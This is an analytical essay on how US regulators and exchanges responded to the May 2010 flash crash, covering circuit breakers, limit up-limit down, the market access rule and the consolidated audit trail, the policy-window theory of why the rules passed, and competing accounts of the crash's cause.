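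With a reference price of $40, the band runs from $38 to $42. The first 200 shares still sell, because both bids are above $38. The one-cent bid is outside the band, so the central system marks it as unavailable and no exchange may trade against it. Suppose the remaining 300 shares are on offer at $38, the lowest price allowed. The share then enters what the plan calls a limit state, and buyers have 15 seconds to take the shares at $38. If they take all 300, normal trading resumes and the investor has received $19,155 in total. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on every exchange for five minutes, then reopens trading with an auction. The auction can set a much lower price if, for example, the company has just announced disastrous news. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* confirms the band, the 15 seconds and the five-minute pause.

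The earlier rules would have handled this order less well. Under the June 2010 breakers, the one-cent sale would have gone through and triggered the pause, and the exchanges would have had to cancel the sale afterwards. The stub-quote ban would have kept a market maker's bid no lower than the mid-$30s, but on the New York Stock Exchange that bid could be for only one round lot, normally 100 shares.

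### Too early, and in the wrong market?

The timing of the first circuit breakers fits this view poorly, because the exchanges filed them on 18 May, more than four months before the final report.

The exchanges may not have needed the report. By the evening of 6 May, they knew that shares had traded at a penny, because they were cancelling the trades. They could fix that problem without knowing who had started the selling. By 18 May, CFTC and SEC staff had also described the E-mini's five-second pause at 2:45:28 p.m. The final report drew a general lesson from it, that a pause allows time for traders to rethink and for "algorithms to reset their parameters" (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Schapiro said that the report "reaffirms the importance" of several steps the SEC had already taken (ThinkAdvisor, 2010), though she was unlikely to say otherwise about her own agency's work.

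The stub-quote ban is much better evidence for this view than any circuit breaker, because it makes sense only if stub quotes were part of the problem. The exchanges filed the proposed ban on 17 September, and the SEC cited the final report when approving it in November.

A more damaging objection is that the fall began in futures, while these rules mostly deal with shares. None of the five rules would have restricted the large E-mini seller's program, however much of the crash it caused. In December 2010, Schapiro listed "large order execution algorithms that can operate in unexpected ways" among the issues the SEC was still examining.

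Defenders of the view can reply that two things went wrong on 6 May: futures and shares fell together, and then a minority of shares and funds collapsed. The pause in futures seems to have worked, but CFTC and SEC staff found sales against stub quotes between 2:50 and 2:55 p.m., at least four minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. The collapse in those shares therefore had separate causes, and the SEC, which does not regulate futures, addressed them.

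This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it narrows the view. The rules closely matched the last causes in the chain, where sell orders met an empty order book, but did much less about why the book was empty. Schapiro had called the missing buyers the most significant fault in May. In September the SEC said its staff were considering "more meaningful obligations" for market makers, but the ban that followed only required them to bid within 8% of the best price. A market maker can still comply while following a fast-falling best price down.

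### What happened in later shocks

The evidence on whether the repairs worked is mixed. Moise and Flaherty compared trading before and after limit up-limit down, which the exchanges phased in between April 2013 and May 2014. Pauses became rarer in large companies' shares and more frequent in those of smaller companies. In the plan's second phase, smaller companies' shares had pauses on every day the economists examined, against 18% of days for large companies' shares. After a pause, prices tended to return to the range allowed before it, which suggests that many pauses happened during a brief shortage of buyers, the problem Schapiro had described. But the economists found no fewer cancelled trades overall than under the first circuit breakers. Cancelled trades are only a rough measure of mistaken ones, because the data did not show why each trade had been cancelled.

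The bands' first severe test came on 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy drove prices down as US markets opened. The bands triggered 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, although 80% of such products had no halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told an advisory committee that some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, according to Markets Media.

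Part of the explanation may be that the safeguards interfered with one another. Arbitrageurs will buy a fund that looks too cheap only if they can value and sell the shares it holds. That morning, safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange. This can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies also swung wildly, even though all of Nasdaq's shares opened on schedule. Another study by SEC economists, Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came from a jump in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers willing to quote prices. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to pause.

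According to Compliance Week (2016), inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded made matters worse. Schapiro had made much the same complaint in 2010. The exchanges then made their procedures for halting and reopening more alike. They also changed the reference price for shares that had not yet traded that day. Under the original plan, it was the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, which could be far from any realistic price if few people were quoting. Since 2016 it has been the previous day's closing price. In *Aug. 24, 2015 Flash Crash Part Of Wall St. History*, an executive at the exchange group Bats reported "a marked reduction" in pauses after these changes. Bats owned the website that published the article.

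The revised market-wide breakers first halted trading in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered them four times in eight trading days. The times and the falls in the S&P 500 come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
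| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

If the first trigger had still been a 10% fall, but measured on the S&P 500, trading would have halted only on 16 March. The lower trigger adopted after the flash crash therefore made a practical difference. All 9,000-plus shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

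Futures trading was slower to stop. Staff at the futures exchange learned of each trigger on a conference call and halted trading by hand about a minute after it, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Ten years after a crash that had spread from futures to shares within minutes, the two markets still relied on people on a call to coordinate their halts.

### Do pauses calm prices?

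The working group concluded that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market "without causing harm". Quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and the halts did not seem to drive traders away from the reopening auctions. But the group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, whose rules governed the halts, with advisers from large investment and trading firms. It also could not observe what would have happened on the same mornings without a halt.

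Critics worry that a trigger for halting trading can draw prices toward it. If traders expect a halt when the market has fallen 7%, those who want to sell may rush to do so at 6% and so bring on the halt. In 2016, a subcommittee of an SEC advisory committee cited signs of this "magnet effect" in China and proposed moving the first US trigger back to about 10%. The working group found no such effect in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then reversed before reaching the first trigger, and on 16 March it stopped short of the second trigger at 13%. The one member who had also served on the subcommittee agreed that the evidence no longer supported a change.

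The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reached a similar conclusion from detailed trading data. Its researchers found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, and that returns steadied afterwards. Exchanges also have an interest in that conclusion. Four halts are a small sample, especially as one began a second after the market opened, too soon for traders to rush to trade before it.

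*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the same four halts, found more mixed results. Right after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between bids and offers was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that, on balance, the halts helped stabilize the market.

Theory also gives reason for doubt. "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", a paper by the MIT finance professor Hui Chen and others that MIT Sloan summarized, models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, having a breaker generally lowers share prices. Chen also asked whether the market needed to be stopped so often in March 2020, when investors were reacting to a real economic shock. His question is a fair one about market-wide halts, but it applies less to pauses in single shares,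 since a company whose shares cost $40, then a penny, then $40 again within minutes has not suffered an economic shock.

### When the safeguard itself failed

Between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. on 3 June 2024, one of the central systems that calculate price bands sent out faulty ones, possibly because of a new software release, according to a statement from the system's operator that The Stack (2024) quoted. The New York Stock Exchange wrongly halted trading in about 40 stocks (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*, 2024). At about 9:50 a.m., Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway fell within seconds from about $622,000 to about $185 (Interactive Brokers, *IBKR Trading Notice*, 2024).

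That is almost exactly the kind of trade that limit up-limit down was meant to prevent. Before 2010, a share's price could collapse because there was no common price band. The 2024 collapse happened while the common band was faulty, and the operator switched to a backup data center that was still running the previous version of the software. Because every exchange relies on the same bands, an error in them can affect many shares at once.

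The rules on mistaken trades worked better. That evening the exchange cancelled every Berkshire trade at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024). The cut-off was about 3% below the price before the collapse, the same margin the 2010 standards set for shares costing more than $50. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, the exchanges let trades stand even when shares sold for more than 50% below their price minutes earlier.

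## The view that incidents released rules already in preparation

On 2 June 2010, four weeks after the flash crash, Schapiro opened a public roundtable on how the share markets worked. She said that "even prior to May 6, the Commission had already launched initiatives" to strengthen them. According to the SEC transcript, she listed proposals to prohibit flash orders, make dark pools (venues that do not display their orders) more transparent, stop brokers from giving customers unfiltered access to exchanges, and make large traders identify themselves. The SEC had proposed the consolidated audit trail a week before the roundtable. It had announced the roundtable itself about a month before the crash.

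On this view, officials had already drafted the rules for other reasons and the crash gave them the chance to finish, so neither its cause nor the public story about it determined the rules' content. The view applies to three rules that the SEC adopted between November 2010 and July 2012, on brokers' risk checks, large traders and the audit trail. It does not apply to the circuit breakers or the stub-quote ban, which the exchanges filed only after the crash.

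### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon distinguished three simultaneous and mostly independent processes. Officials come to see some conditions as problems. Specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups circulate proposals and revise them for years. Elections, the public mood and organized pressure change what is politically possible.

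A proposal becomes law when someone joins all three during a policy window, a short period in which change is possible. A disaster can open such a window. Because the window soon closes, a proposal already worked out has a great advantage, and its supporters will present it as the answer to whatever problem has just appeared.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at practically the same time. Such an event draws attention to an issue and helps groups that already wanted change. One of his cases was the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill. Birkland later asked whether officials learn from disasters, meaning that they change policy in ways that reflect what went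 wrong.

For the 2010 crash, Kingdon's account predicts that the draft rules will predate the crash and that their main provisions will survive it with a new justification. Birkland's account predicts a burst of attention and lobbying. If officials also learned from the crash, the final texts should contain changes that correspond to events on 6 May. Comparing the drafts with the adopted rules is therefore a reasonable way to find out how much the crash contributed.

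### The record before 6 May

Most of the SEC's program dates from the summer of 2009, when newspapers and senators were already attacking high-speed trading. On 28 July Senator Ted Kaufman of Delaware called for a ban on flash orders, and on 21 August he wrote to Schapiro asking for a comprehensive review of market structure. The SEC proposed the ban in September and the dark-pool rules in November.

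In January 2010 the SEC published its concept release on market structure, where it described these proposals as the first results of a comprehensive review. It asked whether the rules had kept pace with trading technology and whether high-frequency trading created systemic risks, but cautioned that it had reached no final conclusions. By June it had received more than 170 comment letters.

The SEC proposed the market access rule at the same time as the concept release, and the large-trader rule on 14 April, three weeks before the crash. It proposed the audit trail on 26 May, after the crash, but Schapiro (2010) said in *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting* that a task force from across the agency had been working on it since "last summer".

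| Rule | First proposed | What it acts on | Likely effect on the 2010 crash | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-order ban | September 2009 | Brief previews of orders for some traders | None | Unequal access to prices | Never adopted |
| Dark-pool disclosure | November 2009 | Trading interest hidden from the public | Little or none | Public access to price information | Never adopted as proposed |
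| Market access rule | January 2010 | Orders that reach an exchange unchecked | Little | Errors and excessive risk in automated trading | Adopted November 2010 |
| Large-trader reporting | April 2010 | Trading records that don't identify big traders | None on prices; a faster inquiry | Lack of data on large traders | Adopted July 2011 |
| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | Records scattered across markets | None on prices; a faster inquiry | Fraud detection and reconstruction of events | Adopted July 2012 |

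The dates strongly support this view. The SEC's rule on funds' use of derivatives, first proposed in 2015 and adopted in 2020, was also in preparation before the volatility spike of 2018. The proposals do less well on the third question, since none of the five would have done much to stop the crash. One would expect this of rules that officials had drafted with other problems in mind.

### What changed between the drafts and the rules

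The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to run automated risk checks before orders reach an exchange. The SEC was particularly worried about brokers that let customers' orders through unchecked. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily US share volume, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

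In its January proposal, the SEC gave the example of a trading program that malfunctions and keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20. At 1,000 orders a second, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. The SEC therefore wanted brokers to block orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits or that appeared to be mistakes. Brokers would have to control these checks themselves and apply them to their own trading as well as their customers'.

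The rule that the SEC adopted on 3 November 2010 kept all the main duties in the January draft. One change loosened the rule by letting a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that was itself a registered broker. Another extended it to customers who were not brokers but traded directly on an alternative trading system, such as a dark pool, by making the broker running the system responsible for checking their orders. Neither change corresponds to anything investigators found about 6 May. The largest seller that day was trading futures, which the rule does not cover.

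The crash may have led the SEC to adopt the rule sooner. Adoption took ten months from the proposal, compared with 26 for the audit trail. But the comment period had closed on 29 March, five weeks before the crash, and the SEC might have finished by November anyway.

The crash clearly affected how officials argued for the audit trail rule. Schapiro began her statement on 26 May with the Dow's fall of 573 points in five minutes. She said that reconstructing the day was taking longer than the SEC would have liked, because more than 19 billion shares had changed hands and each market kept its own records, some of them incomplete. The SEC's proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), puts at least as much weight on catching fraud and manipulation, and states in a footnote that the system would have "significantly enhanced" the agency's ability to reconstruct the events of 6 May quickly.

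The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) sets out several ways in which the final rule was weaker than the draft. The draft had required exchanges and brokers to report most events in real time, but the final rule gave them until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. It also dropped the requirement that every order carry one identifier from start to finish, and required only that the central database be able to link each order's records. Small brokers could be given three years to comply instead of two. The SEC made these changes after reading 64 comment letters, many of which objected to the cost and to real-time reporting.

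If the SEC had rewritten the audit trail around the crash, futures would have been the obvious addition, since the fall began in the E-mini. Neither version includes them, although adding them would have required the CFTC's involvement. Next-day reporting does little harm to the purpose Schapiro stressed in May, which was reconstructing a crash afterward, but it is too late for anyone trying to intervene during one.

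The SEC meant the large-trader rule as a stopgap while it built the audit trail. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC and receives an identification number. Brokers attach the number to the trader's records and report the time of each trade, which the older records lacked. This information would have helped the investigators of the 2010 crash, but the SEC had published the idea for the rule before the crash.

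On the whole, these texts fit Kingdon's prediction better than the idea that officials learned from the event. The crash added urgency and supplied a vivid new argument for the audit trail, but it had little visible effect on what the rules required.

### The flash-order ban

The flash-order ban is a useful test of this view because it had a finished draft, heavy press coverage and support from senators and the SEC's chair, yet it was not adopted. This suggests that public attention and political support are not always enough to get a prepared rule adopted.

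The SEC's *Elimination of Flash Order Exception From Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* (2009) explains how flash orders work. Suppose the lowest offer for a share is $20.15, on exchange B, and an order to buy arrives at exchange A, where nobody is offering at that price. Exchange A would normally send the order to B. With a flash order, it first shows the order to traders who receive its own data feed, usually for less than a second. If one of them sells at $20.15, exchange A keeps the business, and the trader who had publicly offered that price on exchange B does not get the sale.

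Exchanges must normally include their best bids and offers in the public price data. Flash orders relied on a 1978 exception for bids that traders called out on exchange floors and withdrew at once if nobody accepted. The SEC thought the exception had outlived its purpose and feared a two-tiered market, in which only people with fast computers and the right data could see some of the best prices.

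The draft followed a short, confused burst of publicity. The Columbia Journalism Review's *NYT Flashes Confusion in HFT Reporting* (2009) traces the publicity from trade magazines to blogs to a front-page New York Times article on 24 July. Senator Charles Schumer criticized the SEC that evening. At one point in August, "flash orders" was the second most popular search on Google Trends. The reviewer, Nina Mehta, argued that the Times had conflated flash orders with high-frequency trading, most of which did not depend on them. Charles Duhigg, who wrote the article, replied that his reporting had found many high-frequency traders using flash data.

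The exchanges Nasdaq and BATS gave up flash orders by 1 September 2009, before the SEC published its proposal to ban them. In July 2010, two months after the crash, the SEC reopened the comment period to ask more about options markets, where exchanges used flash orders differently. Direct Edge, the trading venue that had introduced flash orders for shares in 2006, dropped them in early 2011. The SEC never adopted the ban, and the 1978 exception is still in the rule.

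The most likely reason is that the problem had mostly gone away in the share market, while the case for a ban in options was weaker. The SEC had acknowledged that flash orders could benefit some traders. Investigators did not link the crash to flash orders, despite the similar names, so it added no support for the ban.

The three proposals that became rules all dealt with malfunctions or with finding out what had happened, while the two that failed were mainly about fairness on an ordinary trading day. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the crash helped only the drafts that officials could plausibly connect with it. This is consistent with Kingdon's theory, in which a proposal has to be attached to a problem, but it is evidence against the simpler claim that any incident will release whatever rules are already drafted.

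### The audit trail after its window closed

The audit trail proved much harder to build than to adopt. By September 2019, seven years after the rule, the exchanges and FINRA were so far behind that the SEC, in its *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2019), sought to make them publish a complete timetable and quarterly progress reports, with financial consequences for delay. Brokers began reporting in phases in 2020.

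The system also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA first approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025. They cut it to about $156 million for 2026, still nearly three times the estimate. In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC attributed much of the increase to the volume of data. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024.

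The parties then went to court over who should pay. The American Securities Association, a brokers' trade group, challenged the SEC's funding order, and a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck it down in 2025. The court held that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers, and that it had relied on an outdated cost analysis. In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that splits the bill into thirds, with one third each for the exchanges and FINRA, the buyers' brokers, and the sellers' brokers. It stops charging brokers after March 2028. The association challenged this order too. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all.

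The SEC removed part of the original design in response to privacy objections. The 2010 proposal would have identified the "ultimate customer" behind each order. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. It dropped the names and addresses of individual Americans in 2025, and in January 2026 it ended the collection of customer information altogether. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trading across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

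Even so, the objections have continued. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers* (Randall, 2026) reported in July that the American Securities Association was citing an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof of the continuing risk.

There is little evidence that the audit trail has sped up the reconstruction of any event. SEC staff used its data in an October 2021 report on GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares had soared that January as small investors rushed to buy. That report took more than eight months, while the 2010 report, prepared without an audit trail, took less than five. The comparison is unfair because the audit trail was still incomplete in 2021 and the staff may have been in less of a hurry. The audit trail is the only source that lets regulators follow orders across all the share and options markets, but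 in April 2026 the SEC was still asking the public whether it needed the system to do its job.

The dispute has since moved to who should run the CAT. In August 2026, the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), pointed to lower costs and the end of personal data reporting as progress already made (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). SIFMA, the main trade group for brokers, blamed the system's governance for cost overruns and asked the SEC to fund the system from the agency's own budget (*It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*).

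On 20 November the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, the 2012 rule that created the audit trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would own and run the system with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would report much the same information directly to it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two compliant firms' clocks could be a tenth of a second apart, which is a long time in automated trading. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

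This history suggests that a policy window has limits. The crash helped officials argue for the rule, but it could not settle who would pay for the system or how much regulators should know about investors. Those questions became urgent only years after the crash.

### Where the drafts came from

Defenders of the other views can reasonably reply that a rule drafted before one crash may still have been a response to an earlier failure, or to an earlier public story. The draft's date alone therefore cannot rule out the influence of either.

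The market access proposal is the clearest example. The SEC listed the incidents behind it. In December 2005 a trader at the Japanese firm Mizuho Securities tried to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each, which cost the firm at least $225 million. In September 2008 many mistaken orders from a single firm drove Google's shares down 93% at one point. A year later, a Texas broker, Southwest Securities, reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. Automated checks on each order before it reached the market would have addressed all of these failures fairly directly.

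The two data rules have an even longer history. After the crash of October 1987, investigators had trouble working out who had sold what. A 1990 Senate report, quoted in the SEC's 2010 audit trail proposal, found that the trading records regulators could request from brokers suited investigations of single shares but were not designed for reconstructing a whole market's trading. Congress gave the SEC power to track large traders that year. The agency proposed rules in 1991 and 1994 but did not adopt them. In May 2010 its staff were still using an electronic version of the same records, which did not include the time of each trade. Officials had known about the fault for two decades, but it took another crash to get them to act.

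The flash-order ban, by contrast, came out of the public story of July 2009. The wider review did too, in part, since Kaufman asked for it a few weeks after reading the Times article into the Congressional Record. The SEC did not credit that article in its concept release, and it had its own reasons to examine a market that had changed so much in five years. Still, not everything the agency was considering in early 2010 was free from public pressure.

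The view is therefore right about when officials wrote these rules, but it is much less convincing as an account of their reasons. It still explains why a rule adopted after one failure may fit a different failure better. In January 2010, the SEC gave the example of a faulty program repeating its orders while nobody noticed. That example has little in common with the flash crash, but it is close to what happened at Knight Capital two and a half years later, when the market access rule was already in force.

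## The view that the official cause is itself in dispute

Nobody can say whether a rule followed the cause of the flash crash without knowing what the cause was. In September 2010 the heads of the SEC and the CFTC said that their staff's final report "identifies what happened". The exchange that runs the E-mini market objected the next day. Over the following years, others blamed fast traders, one-sided trading, broken links between markets and a man trading from his parents' house in west London.

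If these people can't agree, two of the four questions have no firm answer for 2010. A rule on large selling programs addresses the cause if one such program brought the market down, but otherwise it addresses only a story in an official report.

### The official account, step by step

The report's summary, most of which MarketWatch reprinted in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins by describing an already weak market. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The value of waiting bids for E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

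At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The report did not name the group, but Reuters identified it from exchange documents as the money manager Waddell & Reed, according to Stabroek News' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010). The group's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the group had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with programs that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

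High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. Arbitrageurs also bought E-mini contracts while selling shares or SPY, a large exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. Over those four minutes the E-mini and SPY each fell about 3%.

Then the market ran short of buyers who meant to keep what they bought. High-frequency traders started buying contracts and reselling them to one another, which the report called a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, and waiting bids fell to $58 million. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began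 to rise.

There was a separate crisis in shares. Many firms' trading systems had shut off automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the price data were wrong and whether the exchanges would cancel their trades, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number stayed out of the market. Dealers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending them to the exchanges, which already had too few buyers. Even so, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. Some of the trades against stub quotes were purchases, at prices as high as $100,000.

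### How a selling program can misread the market

In the official account, the selling raised trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. This loop makes the account an explanation rather than a list of events. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the report came out, identified the loop as the core of that explanation.

Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Long-term investors are willing to buy 900 a minute at the current price, and the price holds. Then intermediaries start passing contracts back and forth, and volume triples to 30,000. The program now sells 2,700 a minute, although no new investor has arrived. Either the extra 1,800 contracts go to intermediaries who want to get rid of them, or the price falls until someone else wants them. These numbers are invented, but the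 program actually sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low, an average of roughly 2,700 a minute.

The feedback loop between the program's sales and trading volume very likely made the program sell faster, but it is much less clear that the loop could have kept going without other sellers. Each contract the program sells adds one trade to that minute's volume, which makes the program sell 0.09 more contracts in the next minute. That effect dies out quickly. But if intermediaries pass each contract on, so that it produces *k* trades within the minute, the program sells 0.09 × *k* more contracts in the next. The loop sustains itself only if this number is above 1, which requires *k* to be more than 11. Kirilenko and colleagues put the total volume during the crash and recovery at 14 times the size of the program, but that total includes all the trading that other people's orders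 produced. The multiple for the program alone must have been lower, and may not have reached 11.

The program also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts between the pause and about 2:51 p.m., or around 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising quickly. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to push the market down when people were willing to buy.

### Was the seller to blame?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed out that Waddell & Reed had sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising, and that it had accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the low. CME added that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's trading, and that Waddell & Reed had sold them in small batches, so nobody else could see how large the order was. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash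 crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini during the sell-off and that markets normally absorbed trades as large as its own easily.

Both companies had an obvious interest in this argument, but the figures are useful. The figure of less than 5% need not contradict the official account of a program that sold 9% of volume, because the 9% was a share of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, that is only 4.5% of the current minute's volume. A small share of sales at the end also doesn't rule out that the program had used up the willing buyers earlier.

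Subtracting the program's sales from the trading records doesn't settle the matter either. Kirilenko and colleagues report that during the 13-minute fall, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 83,600 contracts more than they bought, while investors who were adding to theirs bought about 49,700 more than they sold. The gap of about 34,000 is almost exactly what the program sold, so without the program, buying and selling would have roughly matched. But the other sellers in the first group sold more than 48,000 contracts, and removing 34,000 of those would have closed the gap just as well. The program stands out because it was one large order from one customer, and because its design was careless for such an unsettled market.

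The press settled on a single cause more readily. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* attributed it to "one big, bad trade", although Chilton had read the same report and concluded that "there was no one culprit". The public story had been about high-speed traders in May. It now included a mutual fund company from Kansas, and this time it came from the regulators' own staff.

Later research weakened the case against the company. The finance professor Albert Menkveld obtained the seller's trading records, timed to the millisecond, for *Anatomy of the Flash Crash*. The paper concludes, as quoted in Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), that the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep price falls before the pause. About 300 milliseconds after the seller's trades, other traders sold heavily and the price fell sharply. The paper also found that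 the seller had not followed the volume target blindly and had timed trades to benefit from brief price rises.

That last finding conflicts with the official report, which said the program took no account of price. The 300-millisecond delay is easier to reconcile with the report. If other traders' programs reacted to the seller's orders, the seller contributed to the crash, but only through those programs. Menkveld's paper suggests reading the crash as a product of "agent interaction", and the official report does too in its more cautious passages.

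### What the fast traders did

Nanex, a market-data company in Illinois, was the loudest critic of the report. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, called the fund group's program a red herring, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Nanex blamed high-frequency traders and compared them to eighth graders who break up a first-grade game of dodgeball, according to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. Nanex later studied new data on the fund group's trades and concluded that the program had been "very well behaved" and had stopped completely when prices fell sharply, the trade publication ai-CIO reported. Nanex also concluded that the firms that bought the program's contracts had resold them in bursts of 2,000 or more, as fast as they could.

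Nanex also stressed that most of the fund group's selling came after the crash. The official report doesn't dispute this, since by its figures 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold then. The two disagree about how the program behaved before the low, and whether the program or those who bought from it should count as the cause.

Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on that question. For 3 to 6 May 2010, they could see every regular trade in the main E-mini contract, the account on each side, and which side had acted on the other's waiting order. They sorted 15,422 accounts by behavior, classing those that traded a lot but never held much for long as intermediaries. They labeled the 16 busiest intermediaries "high-frequency traders".

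These 16 accounts together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and a chart of their holdings on 6 May looks like one from any other day. The economists take this as evidence that high-frequency traders did not set off the crash. Holdings this small also mean that these traders could absorb very little of a 75,000-contract sale.

The economists explain the harm with an example in which bids for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00. Fast traders sell 100 contracts to those bidders, then immediately bid for 100 at 999.75, the next price down. If the selling continues, they buy their contracts back a quarter of a point cheaper and make $1,250. On the three ordinary days, the fast traders' 16 accounts made about 34% of all sales into waiting bids, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before the price dropped a level. The fast traders also left fewer of their own orders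 waiting to be filled. Just before the price rose a level, their share of the waiting orders that were filled fell from the usual 34% to 29%, while the slower market makers' share rose from 13% to 16%.

The evidence for 6 May itself is weaker than the example suggests. The high-frequency accounts' share of those last sales was only 39% that day. The share of another group, classed in the study as opportunistic traders, rose from 21% to 34%. The economists suspect that some of these traders were also fast and were running arbitrage between markets. If so, how much blame "high-frequency traders" get depends partly on how the accounts were sorted.

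The paper's emphasis also changed. The 2011 version says that high-frequency traders' responses made the day's volatility worse, and the 2014 version says they contributed to it by trading ahead of others. The abstract of the version published in 2017 says only that their trading pattern "did not change when prices fell". These statements are compatible, because a trading pattern that is harmless on a quiet day may do damage in a panic. In a post for LSE Business Review, the same economists still held that such firms are not just electronic versions of traditional market makers. But a legislator who read only the first abstract would have a rather different idea of what needed fixing than one who read only the last.

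Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the data are confidential, and the economists wrote that other researchers were unlikely ever to validate their results. The official report also based part of its account of the trigger on the study's first draft, so the study is not independent confirmation of the report.

### Signs of trouble before the fall

Some researchers think the important failure came before the steep fall. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), the economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara measured how one-sided trading had become. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and compares the buying and selling in each. If buyers initiate trades for 10,000 of the 40,000 contracts in a block and sellers initiate trades for the other 30,000, the imbalance is 20,000 out of 40,000, or 0.5. VPIN is the average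 imbalance over many recent blocks. When it is high, market makers repeatedly take the losing side of trades, and at some point they leave the market.

The economists reported that the measure had been rising well before the crash. They proposed a financial contract based on it, which market makers could use to insure themselves and so stay in the market. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed the finding in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). By their calculation, the measure peaked after the crash and mostly reflected trading volume. If they are right, the measure would have been of little use as a warning.

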